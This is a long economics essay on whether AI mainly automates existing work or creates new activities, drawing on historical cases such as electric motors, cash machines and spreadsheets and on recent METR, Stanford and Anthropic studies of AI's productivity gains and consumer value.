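Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) found in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* that the price of light in Britain fell to less than a three-thousandth of its old level between 1800 and 2000, while the amount each person used rose 6,500 times. Almost all the light people in Britain now use is therefore additional to what people used in 1800. It goes on street lamps, night shifts, floodlit football and empty rooms.

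Those figures overstate how responsive demand for light was to price. Spending on light per person roughly doubled over the two centuries, while income per person rose about fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of what it had been. If people would have bought light in proportion to their income at an unchanged price, the price elasticity was about 0.76, meaning that the fall in price by itself would have reduced spending on light. A market can gain thousands of new uses even as its share of people's budgets shrinks.

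Official statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus calculates that a conventional price index overstates the rise in that price since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Statisticians followed the price of each fuel in turn but did not count the saving when households switched to a better lamp.

### Electric motors

Electricity is a favourite example of a technology whose benefits were delayed. According to History News Network, light bulbs arrived in 1879 and New York and London had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was hardly a sign that electricity was making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David compared electricity with computers at a time when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving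 American factory machinery in 1899 and took about two decades to reach half. The gain in productivity came in the early 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

A steam-powered factory ran from one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. Engineers stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shaft, and the whole system had to turn even if only one machine was needed. The first owners to try electricity replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved little or nothing because, as Noahpinion explains, burning coal to generate electricity that then turns a shaft uses more coal than turning the shaft directly.

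Then engineers fitted one motor to each small group of machines, and eventually one to every machine. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could stop one machine without stopping the rest, and add capacity wherever work piled up. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that the energy it saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

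Economists measure that kind of gain as total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing, TFP grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that growth in motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of that acceleration. Motors may not have caused all of that half, since industries that bought many of them were probably modernising in other ways too. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, place the surge after the First World War and attribute it to a new kind of factory that saved fixed capital as well as labour. Wages had also risen sharply by then, which gave owners a reason to rebuild.

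Some causes of the delay were simple. While electric motors drove only a twentieth of the machinery, even excellent use of them could not noticeably change the national figures. Owners also had good reason to keep a working steam-powered mill until it wore out.

Noahpinion takes the electric factory as a sign that AI's large gains will come from new business models, and points out that it needed new workers, including machine-tool operators, production planners and quality inspectors. But the rebuilt factories mostly made the same goods as before, with less labour and capital per item. The gains were large, but they are weaker evidence for new activities than they seem. The new activities came mainly from electricity's uses outside the factory, in radio sets and refrigerators, and from cheaper goods. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s, partly because of electric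 motors, and millions of people who had never owned a car or a carriage began to drive.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines pay out money and take deposits, which is a large part of a teller's job. The first American one opened in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

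Bessen offers two reasons. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run by cutting the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers used the saving to open more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Second, the remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and other services, particularly to small businesses.

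The first explanation, extra branches, can explain why teller jobs roughly held up but not why they would have increased. Using Bessen's numbers, 100 branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, which is 7% fewer. Changes in the law also gave banks a reason to open branches. Many American states had restricted where a bank could have them but relaxed those rules from the 1970s, and in 1994 Congress let banks open branches across state lines. Bessen's totals do not separate the branches made possible by cheap cash machines from those made possible by the legal changes.

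The new activity that cash machines added was mostly withdrawing cash at midnight and on Sundays, when no teller was on duty, along with some of the selling by bank staff. But much of the withdrawing was the teller's old task, and a good deal of the rest was people taking out £20 or $40 twice a week instead of a larger sum once.

Teller jobs fell later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the drop at nearly 30% since 2010, with just over 340,000 jobs left. That implies about 485,000 tellers in 2010, which differs from the Michigan count, but the loss is large on either count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Tellers*, lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Bureau's main reason is that customers who bank online and pay in cheques by photographing them have less need of a branch. It also expects improved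 cash machines and video kiosks, which do the teller's own work, to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, tested the phone explanation for branch closures by comparing counties before and after 3G arrived. Phone companies introduced 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for convenient banking, county by county. Once a network covered a whole county, the number of bank branches fell by 1.4%, and more than twice as many closed in counties with younger populations. Because networks might have come first to places where banks were changing anyway, the researchers also used lightning to predict 3G coverage, and the effect held. Lightning damages equipment and slows construction but has no obvious influence on what banks do.

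Phones did close branches, but 1.4% is small compared with the loss of three in ten tellers. Jiang and colleagues measured only the effect of 3G arriving in one county compared with another, not the effect of the apps and habits that later spread everywhere. The pandemic also mattered. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional bank of the American central bank, used mobile-phone location data to show that branch visits dropped steeply between 2019 and 2021, after which closures jumped.

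Rather than automating the teller's work, phone banking let customers do it themselves, unpaid and away from the counter. Photographing a cheque instead of queuing to pay it in is existing work that customers now do, but hardly anybody used to check their balance four times a day. Not everybody gained. After 3G arrived, people under 45 were 24.9% less likely to have poor or no access to banking, while people over 45 were 12.6% more likely to.

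### Spreadsheets

Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a large sheet of ruled paper. Changing one figure meant rubbing out and recalculating every total that depended on it. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of having a computer recalculate the totals, and wrote the program with Bob Frankston. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, a 1984 article by the journalist Steven Levy, reprinted by Pocket, records that Bricklin's teachers thought the idea a waste of time because managers already had accountants and secretaries. The program, VisiCalc, went on sale in October 1979.

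The spreadsheet program's first registered owner was an accountant, Allen Sneider. In an account broadcast by Alabama Public Radio (2015), he said the software did in seconds what had taken a person a whole day, and clients began asking for more. They wanted to play what he calls "the what-if game", with questions such as what would happen to the profit if rent went up or the firm opened a second shop. An accountant could have answered these on paper, but each answer would have taken a day, so a client would have asked for only one or two. The software replaced that work and also led to many calculations that clients would not have requested before.

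The Planet Money podcast found 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal* reported a similar pattern in 2017, with the fastest growth among management analysts and financial managers, whose number more than doubled after 1987. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.53 million clerks in 2025 (*Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*) and 1.58 million accountants and auditors in 2024 (*Accountants and Auditors*). It projects that over ten years the number of clerks will fall by 6% and the number of accountants and auditors will rise by 5%.

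These totals are weaker evidence than their popularity suggests. Total American employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so the number of accountants would probably have grown a lot even without VisiCalc. Tax law also grew more complicated, and Congress tightened the rules on auditing in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Some people who would once have been called clerks may now be called accountants. The technology analyst Benedict Evans finds in *Predicting AI job exposure* that firms spent a century automating accounting, from calculating machines to the cloud, while the number of accountants kept rising. He concludes that nobody could have predicted this from a list of the tasks that machines were taking over. Nobody has measured what the thirty extra calculations were worth. Some stopped a firm from opening a bad second shop, while others only made a guess look more precise.

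### Why some changes took forty years and others five

| Technology | Arrival | Large effects | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | 1776 | After 1850 | Firms had to build mills, railways and ships around it |
| Electric motors in factories | 1880s | 1920s | Owners had to rebuild their factories |
| Cash machines | 1969 | 1990s | Banks had to install them and run smaller branches |
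| Spreadsheets | 1979 | Mid-1980s | An accountant had to buy a computer |

The dates for large effects are rough, but the differences between them are too big to be due to imprecision. An accountant could start using VisiCalc without asking anyone else to work differently, and Bresnahan attributes the early profits from AI to this kind of modularity. An electric motor, by contrast, was worth little until somebody had redesigned the building. If AI follows the same pattern, new activities that one person can take up alone should appear within a few years, and those that need a hospital or a court to reorganise should take much longer.

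### Automating ancient Greece

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of automating existing work. He supposes that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, built machines 3,500 years ago that could do every job the Greeks did. The machines herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics, repair carts and burn incense over the sick. Nobody has to work, and labour productivity soars. But the Greeks still have no antibiotics, telephones or aeroplanes, and they live much worse than people do today, because there is a limit to the value of clay pots, even free ones. Brynjolfsson concludes that most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services rather than from cheaper versions of old ones.

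This argument that substitution has a ceiling is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle whether new things matter more over any period that a living person cares about. Suppose, using invented values, that full automation makes the Greeks *K* times better off, once, and that another society gets better off by a fraction *g* each year through new goods alone. The second society catches up after about ln *K* / *g* years. If *K* is 10 and *g* is 0.1%, a generous rate for the ancient world, that takes 2,300 years. At a modern 2%, it takes 115. If automation makes people only a tenth better off, growth of 2% a year overtakes it in five years. The thought experiment allows 3,500 years, which is long enough for almost any steady growth to overtake any single gain.

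Brynjolfsson's choice of goods also favors his conclusion. Few people want a thousand pots, but light was an ancient good too, and people wanted thousands of times more of it when it became cheap. Medicine raises a different problem, because the Greeks were already trying to cure the sick. If the result that matters is a patient who recovers, an antibiotic does an old job far better. Part of what Brynjolfsson counts as new is improvement in things people had always wanted.

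Replacing existing work has historically helped create new activities. About half of American workers farmed in 1870, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Substitution on the farm freed people to become nurses, film editors and programmers, so many of the new goods would not exist without it. The thought experiment also leaves out this link, because it assumes that the Greeks have all their time free and invent nothing with it, which is implausible.

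Daedalus's machines do every job except his own, which is inventing. In a modern economy inventing is paid work, so a machine that took over every task would also take over research. That is strictly substitution, but it would produce new medicines and new machines. Brynjolfsson's ceiling applies to AI that copies what potters do, but much less clearly to AI that can do inventors' work, some of which AI systems already do.

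### What history leaves out

Steam, electricity and spreadsheets are famous because they worked, and a list of past technologies that leaves out the failures makes new activities look more certain than they were. Jevons, for example, had high hopes for engines driven by hot air. One built by Robert Stirling had used about half the coal of a good steam engine, and Jevons predicted a fortune of millions for whoever brought the type into general use, but no one made that fortune. He also thought that uncertain winds would make flying "a commercial impossibility" for ever. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called Jevons's case about coal "over-strained and exaggerated". Jevons understood unusually well how lower costs create demand, but he still could not predict which uses would matter.

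The old cases also differ too much from one another for an average to be meaningful. People could use more coal and light almost without limit. The number of tellers depended on banking law. In nearly every case where employment held up, the machine needed a person to work with it. When language models still made many simple mistakes, Noahpinion argued that AI, too, might add to human work, since power looms, steam shovels and computers all needed operators.

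The number of weavers depended on the amount of cloth multiplied by the labour in each yard. When looms had automated 98% of the labour, mills had to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers, and they did. If looms had automated 99.9%, mills would have had to sell a thousand times as much. If looms had needed no labour, no amount of cloth would have kept weavers employed. Street lighting came close to needing no labour. Towns once paid lamplighters to light the streets by hand each evening. Electric lamps switched on by themselves, and although the streets grew far brighter, the lamplighters had to find other work.

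## Putting a value on work nobody did before

A town that replaced its lamplighters with electric lamps knew how much it had saved, because it no longer paid their wages. It had no such figure for the streets that had never been lit. The council could have calculated the cost of lighting them by hand, but that would have overstated what the light was worth to it, since it had never chosen to hire more lamplighters.

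AI raises the same difficulty. An estimate of hours saved means little for a job that nobody was doing, such as reviewing the emergency calls that supervisors never reached. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT review the research on a question, which would take eight hours by hand. That counts as almost eight hours saved every day. Cunningham, an economist at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, thinks the real gain is much smaller, because hardly anyone would spend eight hours a day on such reviews without ChatGPT.

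Cunningham compares AI to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so weighting the price cut by their old spending, as Hulten's theorem does in growth forecasts, gives a gain close to zero. Once gold is cheap, people might spend 1% of their income on gold taps and saucepans. Those would have cost their entire income at the old price, so weighting by the new spending implies that the machine has made everybody twice as rich. The true gain is how much nicer the gold taps and saucepans are than the ordinary ones they replace.

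### Three measures of the gain

In a May 2026 METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill separate three measures, which they call uplifts. Old tasks are the work a person did in a typical day before AI was available. New tasks are the work the same person chooses once AI is available. New tasks include plenty of ordinary work, so they are not the same as new labour tasks or new activities.

A task takes *h* hours without AI and *m* hours with it. The person did an amount *x* of the task before AI and does an amount *y* with it. Σ means the sum over all the person's tasks, and *u* is the value of a day's work.

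- Uplift on old tasks = Σ*hx* / Σ*mx*, or how many times faster AI makes the old day's work.
- Uplift in value = *u*(*y*) / *u*(*x*), or how many times more valuable the new day is than the old one.
- Uplift on new tasks = Σ*hy* / Σ*my*, or how many times longer the new day's work would take without AI.

Cunningham and Whitfill show that, under some assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

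In the examples, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. AI speeds up the code changes but not the documents. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer needs some of both.

| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
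| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per code change | 1 without AI, ½ with it | 5 without AI, 1 with it |
| Day before AI | 4 documents, 4 changes | 4 documents, 0.8 of a change |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 changes | 4 documents, 4 changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | (4 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 8/6, or +33% | (4 + 4) / (4 + 0.8) = 8/4.8, or +67% |
| Uplift in value | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 5.66/4, or +41% | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 4/1.79, or +124% |
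| Uplift on new tasks | (4 + 8) / (4 + 4) = 12/8, or +50% | (4 + 20) / (4 + 4) = 24/8, or +200% |

The first example shows why value has to lie between the other two. With AI, the engineer's old day of four documents and four code changes takes six hours, which leaves two hours, enough to do a third more of everything. If that is worth a third more, the engineer gains 33% without changing the mix of work, and choosing a better mix can only add to that.

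The upper limit comes from the new day's four documents and eight code changes, which would take twelve hours without AI. The engineer could have done two-thirds of that work in an old eight-hour day and chose not to, so two-thirds of the new day can't be worth more than the old day. The whole new day is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old one. The Soviet economist A. A. Konüs published this reasoning in 1924, about the cost of living rather than working hours.

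The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much, which is doubtful for an engineer whose colleagues will read only so many documents. Without this assumption, each limit still holds, but for a different measure of value. The lower limit applies to how much faster AI lets the engineer match the old day's results, and the upper limit to how much longer the new day's results would have taken before. The argument also assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI helps. There is evidence against this second assumption. An earlier METR study found that people overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, and METR (2026) cites this as a reason to be wary of its own survey on AI's value. People also use AI to learn what it can do, even when it slows them down that day.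 METR accepts that such behaviour could reverse the order of the measures.

Real studies tend to capture one end of the range. In an experiment that METR (2026) reported in February, software developers submitted tasks that they then had to do either with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed much of the work that AI had helped most, and METR regards the result as a probable lower bound on the real gain. Logs of AI use have the opposite bias. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task in 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used the programming agent Claude Code. By these estimates, the staff were between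 1.5 and 13 times faster. Because they had chosen to do these tasks with AI, the researcher treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

The distance between the two ends depends on how readily people swap one kind of work for another when its cost changes. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and high if one will do nearly as well as the other. If a fraction *s* of someone's time before AI went on work that becomes *k* times faster, and *n* is the elasticity minus one, total output rises by a factor of

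((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*ⁿ)^(1/*n*).

Cunningham works this out for someone who spends a tenth of the day on work that AI makes five times faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tenth is the share before AI | Gain if the tenth is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| ½ | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

Someone who says "I spend a tenth of my day on things AI does five times faster" could be gaining 9% or 40%. Cunningham guesses that most of what AI speeds up can easily replace other work. If so, studies that ask people what they do now will overstate the gain.

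Even a calculation based on old tasks can go wrong. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. It applied a fivefold speed-up to the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly used Claude. METR points out that each "task" in the underlying list is a broad group, such as preparing reports and memos, while the speed-up comes from the particular requests people chose to give Claude. Drafting a memo from supplied material may well be five times faster with Claude, but that doesn't mean every memo people wrote before AI would be.

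### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks exceeds uplift in value the most when AI makes very slow work quick. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it appears to save a lot of time but has little value. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A driver who would have bought the Toyota now buys the Cadillac and seems to have saved tens of thousands of dollars, but would never have spent that money. The gain is only the extra value of a Cadillac to someone who would have been content with a Toyota.

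Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report in *Formal Uplift* that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They argue that this did not make the person vastly more productive, because the person had written almost no personal software before. To them, that is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time they would once have taken. They suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being two to ten times more productive while the economy's productivity grows modestly.

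In the call-centre example, the manager buys 2,000 reviews a month at $6 each and all 60,000 when the price falls to 20 cents. Each review is now $5.80 cheaper, so the monthly gain is at least $11,600 (the saving times the old quantity) and at most $348,000 (the saving times the new quantity). The true gain is the area under the demand curve between the two prices, and it depends on what the extra 58,000 reviews are worth.

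| Value of each extra review to the manager | Gain on old reviews | Gain on extra reviews | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from $6 to 20 cents | $11,600 | $168,200 | $179,800 |
| 25 cents | $11,600 | $2,900 | $14,500 |

In both cases the manager buys 2,000 reviews before and 60,000 after, so nobody can tell from the quantities alone which case is real. In the second case, the extra reviews are a Cadillac task, and the upper limit is 24 times too high. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to see how many reviews the manager buys at $3 or at 50 cents.

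### What undone work proves

Cunningham and Whitfill's inference is valid as they state it, because they say that the apps were worth little *relative to their cost*, which was months of work. If those months were worth, say, $20,000 to the person, the inference shows that an app was worth less than $20,000. Building one now shows that it is worth at least the few minutes it takes, perhaps $5. Its value could be anywhere between those figures. The more work an app used to take, the less the inference narrows down its value, so it is least informative about the most striking cases, where years of work have shrunk to an hour.

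Their example also contains stronger evidence. Earlier tools, including the coding program Cursor and the model Claude Opus 4, had already made apps much easier to build, and the same person still didn't bother. If an app would have taken a weekend with those tools, it was worth less to that person than a weekend of work, which is a much tighter limit than months. AI has reduced the effort needed in steps, so when someone takes up an activity gives some idea of how much they value it. People who start after the first reduction probably value the activity highly, and those who wait until it takes no effort probably don't. This works only if they knew about each step when it happened.

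The inference also assumes that people could have done valuable work if they had wanted to, and sometimes they couldn't.

People may have gone without a service before AI because they couldn't afford it. Suppose a tenant with $300 in the bank faces eviction, and a lawyer who would probably save the home charges $2,000. The tenant doesn't hire the lawyer, even though the home is worth far more than $2,000 to them. A reservation price depends on what people are able to pay as well as what they want, so it undervalues whatever AI does for the poor. It also undervalues what AI does for a school or a court with a fixed budget.

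People may not have done the work before because they lacked the skill. The formulas assign every task the number of hours it would take without AI. For a shopkeeper who can't program, that includes the time needed to learn. The shopkeeper could have hired a programmer, but would have had trouble telling a good one from a bad one.

Or they may not have known the work was worth doing, like the family with the faulty hospital bill. In that case, the old cost sets no limit on the work's value.

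The person who decides whether to do the work may also not be the one who benefits. If reviewing more emergency calls leads to better handling, future callers benefit, but the centre's manager may count only part of that benefit. Work that was worth little by itself can become valuable when something else changes, as the retailer's better recommendations did once the stock manager could see them.

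These exceptions have little bearing on Cunningham and Whitfill's example. The person who built the apps worked in a technical field, knew that apps existed and could have made or bought one. It is reasonable to presume that work such people had always left undone was of modest value. Much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from people like this, and the presumption is much weaker for a tenant, a small shop or a hospital patient.

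### Cereal and the price of something that didn't exist

Economists had to value new things long before AI. A price index compares a product's price this year with its price last year, but a new product had no price last year. In 1940 John Hicks argued that the right price for the year before the launch is the lowest one at which nobody would have bought the product, known as its reservation price. The product's arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the price in the shops. Buyers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, which is called consumer surplus.

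To find the reservation price, an economist has to estimate the whole demand curve. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. It was only a slight novelty, since General Mills already sold ordinary Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Using supermarket sales in several cities, Hausman estimated how much shoppers switched between brands as prices changed. He estimated a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48, and a gain to American shoppers of $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents a person.

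Hausman then took into account that General Mills could charge more for its other cereals, because some customers who gave them up would now buy the new brand instead of a competitor's. That reduced the gain to $66.8 million. Hausman estimated that if other new cereals were similar, official statistics had overstated the price of cereal by about 20%.

The top of the curve is the weakest part of the estimate, because Hausman never observed anyone buying the cereal at $7.14 and had to extend the curve beyond the prices in the data. A more cautious method, which continues the curve as a straight line from the average price, gave between $5.55 and $5.94 instead of $7.14. Another formula, popular with theorists because it is easy to work with, assumes some demand at every price and gave a gain about three times as large. Statisticians still have no agreed method. *Estimating the Benefits and Costs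 of New and Disappearing Products* compares several ways of applying Hicks's idea to sales of frozen juice and proposes others.

Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed after Hausman's chapter, found the large gain surprising for what was "surely a 'me, too' product" and suggested that advertising might have inflated the estimate. Hausman assumed that when the price of a cereal rose in many cities at once, its costs had risen. But a national advertising campaign also raises demand, and with it prices, everywhere at once. Shoppers would then keep buying at the higher price because the advertisements had made them want the cereal more, and Hausman's method would overstate their attachment to it and therefore the gain.

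This criticism also applies to estimates for entirely new activities, which need wide margins of error because it is hard to say what even one more kind of Cheerios is worth, with years of sales figures and 160 similar products to compare it with. But Hausman's study also suggests that small novelties can be valuable. Few people needed Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, yet even a third of the estimated gain would be more than $20 million a year.

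### What users say chatbots are worth

Hausman's method needs prices that vary, and most people use chatbots free of charge. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, therefore asked users whether they would give up AI tools for money. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person considered one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month starting the next day.

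The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. The researchers multiplied that value by twelve and by the number of users.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

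For comparison, they put worldwide consumer spending on such tools in 2025 at about $14 billion.

The typical user's answer was far below the average. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for a month for $11.48 or less. In 2025 the figure was about $3, though the paper prints both $3.39 and $2.27. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority of users. The researchers fitted a curve with two unknowns, so their average and median are enough to reconstruct it. On that curve, about three users in ten value a month's access at more than $100, and they account for about nine-tenths of the $172 billion. The curve also implies that about 17% would refuse $500, but only 12% did in the survey, so it may exaggerate how many users have very high valuations. The researchers also cap each valuation at $500, which lowers the total.

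Nobody actually gave up a chatbot for money, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, so they probably use computers more than most. The estimate also relies on how much people would ask for to give AI up, which is usually more than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue, as is standard in economics, that this is the right measure for something people already have. The estimate could also be too low, because someone might ask for more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, and users may forget the AI inside their search engine. Bias that stays the same from one survey to the next affects the estimated growth less than the estimated level, so the evidence that the value is growing is stronger than the evidence that it is $172 billion.

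The survey doesn't separate new activities from old ones. Someone might miss ChatGPT because it drafts emails they used to write themselves, which is substitution, or because they can ask it about a rash at midnight, which may be new. Nearly half the respondents also used AI for work, so part of the value they report may also show up in their employers' productivity. The $172 billion is an estimate of the total value of chatbots to their users, and an unknown part of it comes from new activities.

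A laboratory experiment can come closer to valuing what is new. In *Creative destruction* (2026), participants use a coding agent to improve one of seven simple black-and-white video games. Another participant then says how much, up to $1, they would pay to play the improved game instead of the original, and the designer receives that amount as a bonus. Because the alternative is the original game, the price measures only what the new version adds. The designers also say how much they would pay to do the job rather than skip it, which captures any value they get from making the game. The stakes are small and games are easy to judge, but the same comparison would also work for a report or a household app.

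### New activities that do harm

A survey like the Stanford one asks each user to imagine giving up a product while everybody else keeps it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading that can be. In an experiment with real money, more than 1,000 American college students said what payment they would need to switch off their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. They knew that the researchers might make them an offer at random and hold them to their answer. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the averages.

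| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they want if other students get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone at their university to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, counting students who don't use the platform | $43 | $9 |

The first row suggests the platforms are worth a lot, but the last two suggest the average student would be better off without them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel they have to use something because others do, even though they would rather it did not exist. Such users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. When the researchers asked the same questions about a maps app, only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without it.

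Acemoglu uses an earlier version of these results to ask what would happen if AI mainly created activities of this kind. In that version, users wanted an average of $53 a month to quit alone and would pay $19 for everyone to quit. Acemoglu supposes that a platform could turn the whole $53 into revenue, so each $53 that the economy records as output comes with a $19 loss to users, or 36 cents of harm per dollar. The revenues of the big social media and advertising companies, together with spending on computer attacks and on defence against them, come to about 2% of American GDP. Multiplying the two gives 0.72%. AI could therefore seem to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of it. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.072%.)

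Acemoglu calls the figures only suggestive, and they are probably too high. The published averages are $51 and $15, which reduce the loss to 0.59%. About two-thirds of the company revenue is Alphabet's, which includes worldwide sales of everything from search advertising to cloud computing, but Acemoglu compares the revenue with US GDP alone. He also concedes that Google's search advertising may do less harm than social media. However, the calculation leaves out the students who don't use the platforms and dislike them most, and including them would raise the estimated loss.

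A larger doubt is whether AI will resemble TikTok at all. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect harms like those of social media, and that he puts a number on the bad new tasks but not on the good ones. A reviewer of Acemoglu's paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution asks whether anyone uses Midjourney, an AI image generator, only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. Most people who use it seem to enjoy it.

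That reply is fair for pictures, but not for activities in which one person's gain is another's loss. A job applicant who has AI write forty tailored letters gets ahead only until the other applicants do the same. Employers then need AI to read the letters. The writing and the reading are both new activities that somebody earns money from, but the same people get the jobs. Cyberattacks and the defences against them follow the same pattern, except that the attackers also steal things. The Stanford survey would count the applicant's attachment to ChatGPT as a benefit. Asking users the students' other question, how much they would pay for everyone to stop, would show how much of that attachment is fear of falling behind.

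## How much of today's AI use would not have been done otherwise

Researchers can estimate how much of the work people do with AI is new by asking users what they would have done without it, or by comparing what they produce now with what they produced before. Most published figures instead come from records of what people use AI for. These records don't show whether someone who asked for a sales dashboard would otherwise have built one by hand or gone without.

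Most of the better evidence comes from studies of programmers, who took up AI early and whose tools keep a dated record of every change they make. Programmers are not typical workers, though, and several of the studies come from companies that sell AI.

### What Anthropic's staff would have left undone

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of its programming agent, Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that staff estimated 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Their examples include nice-to-have interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same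 problem.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff what percentage of their current work with Claude was work "that you think wouldn't have happened otherwise". A note in brackets explained that this meant "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". The wording is good because an engineer who read the note would leave out work a colleague would have done instead.

The 27% figure is much less precise than it looks, because staff chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, with no option for "none". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, as is usual, a true share of zero counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The question also didn't specify whether to measure work by time spent or amount produced. Suppose an engineer spends six hours with Claude on planned features that would have taken twelve by hand, and two hours on a dashboard that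 would have taken forty. The dashboard is a quarter of the engineer's time but about three-quarters of the work, if work is measured by the hours it would have taken by hand.

The sample is probably skewed too, towards people with strong feelings about Claude. About half of the respondents answered a notice on Anthropic's internal message channels. The other half came from 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. The form's first question asked respondents for their names, and they all work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have made the answers more positive.

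Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so the 27% of that work that would not have been done otherwise comes to about 16% of everything they did. They also said that Claude let them get 50% more done. If that is right, a third of their output was extra, and only about half of the extra was work that nobody would ever have done. The rest was probably work that would have waited, or that Anthropic would have hired somebody to do.

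Anthropic also found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were "papercut fixes", small improvements that people usually put off, such as tidying badly structured code or making a shortcut for a command. This figure can't be used to check the 27%, because it is a share of tasks rather than of work and covers only one of the kinds of extra work that staff mentioned. Transcripts also don't show whether the engineer would eventually have made the fix anyway.

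METR found a higher share in a much smaller check, which it did while estimating how much time its staff saved with Claude Code. It looked at eight code changes by one employee in January 2026. The employee would not have made three and a half of them without AI, and those would have taken about 47% of the time needed to do all eight by hand. A sample this small shows only that the share can be large.

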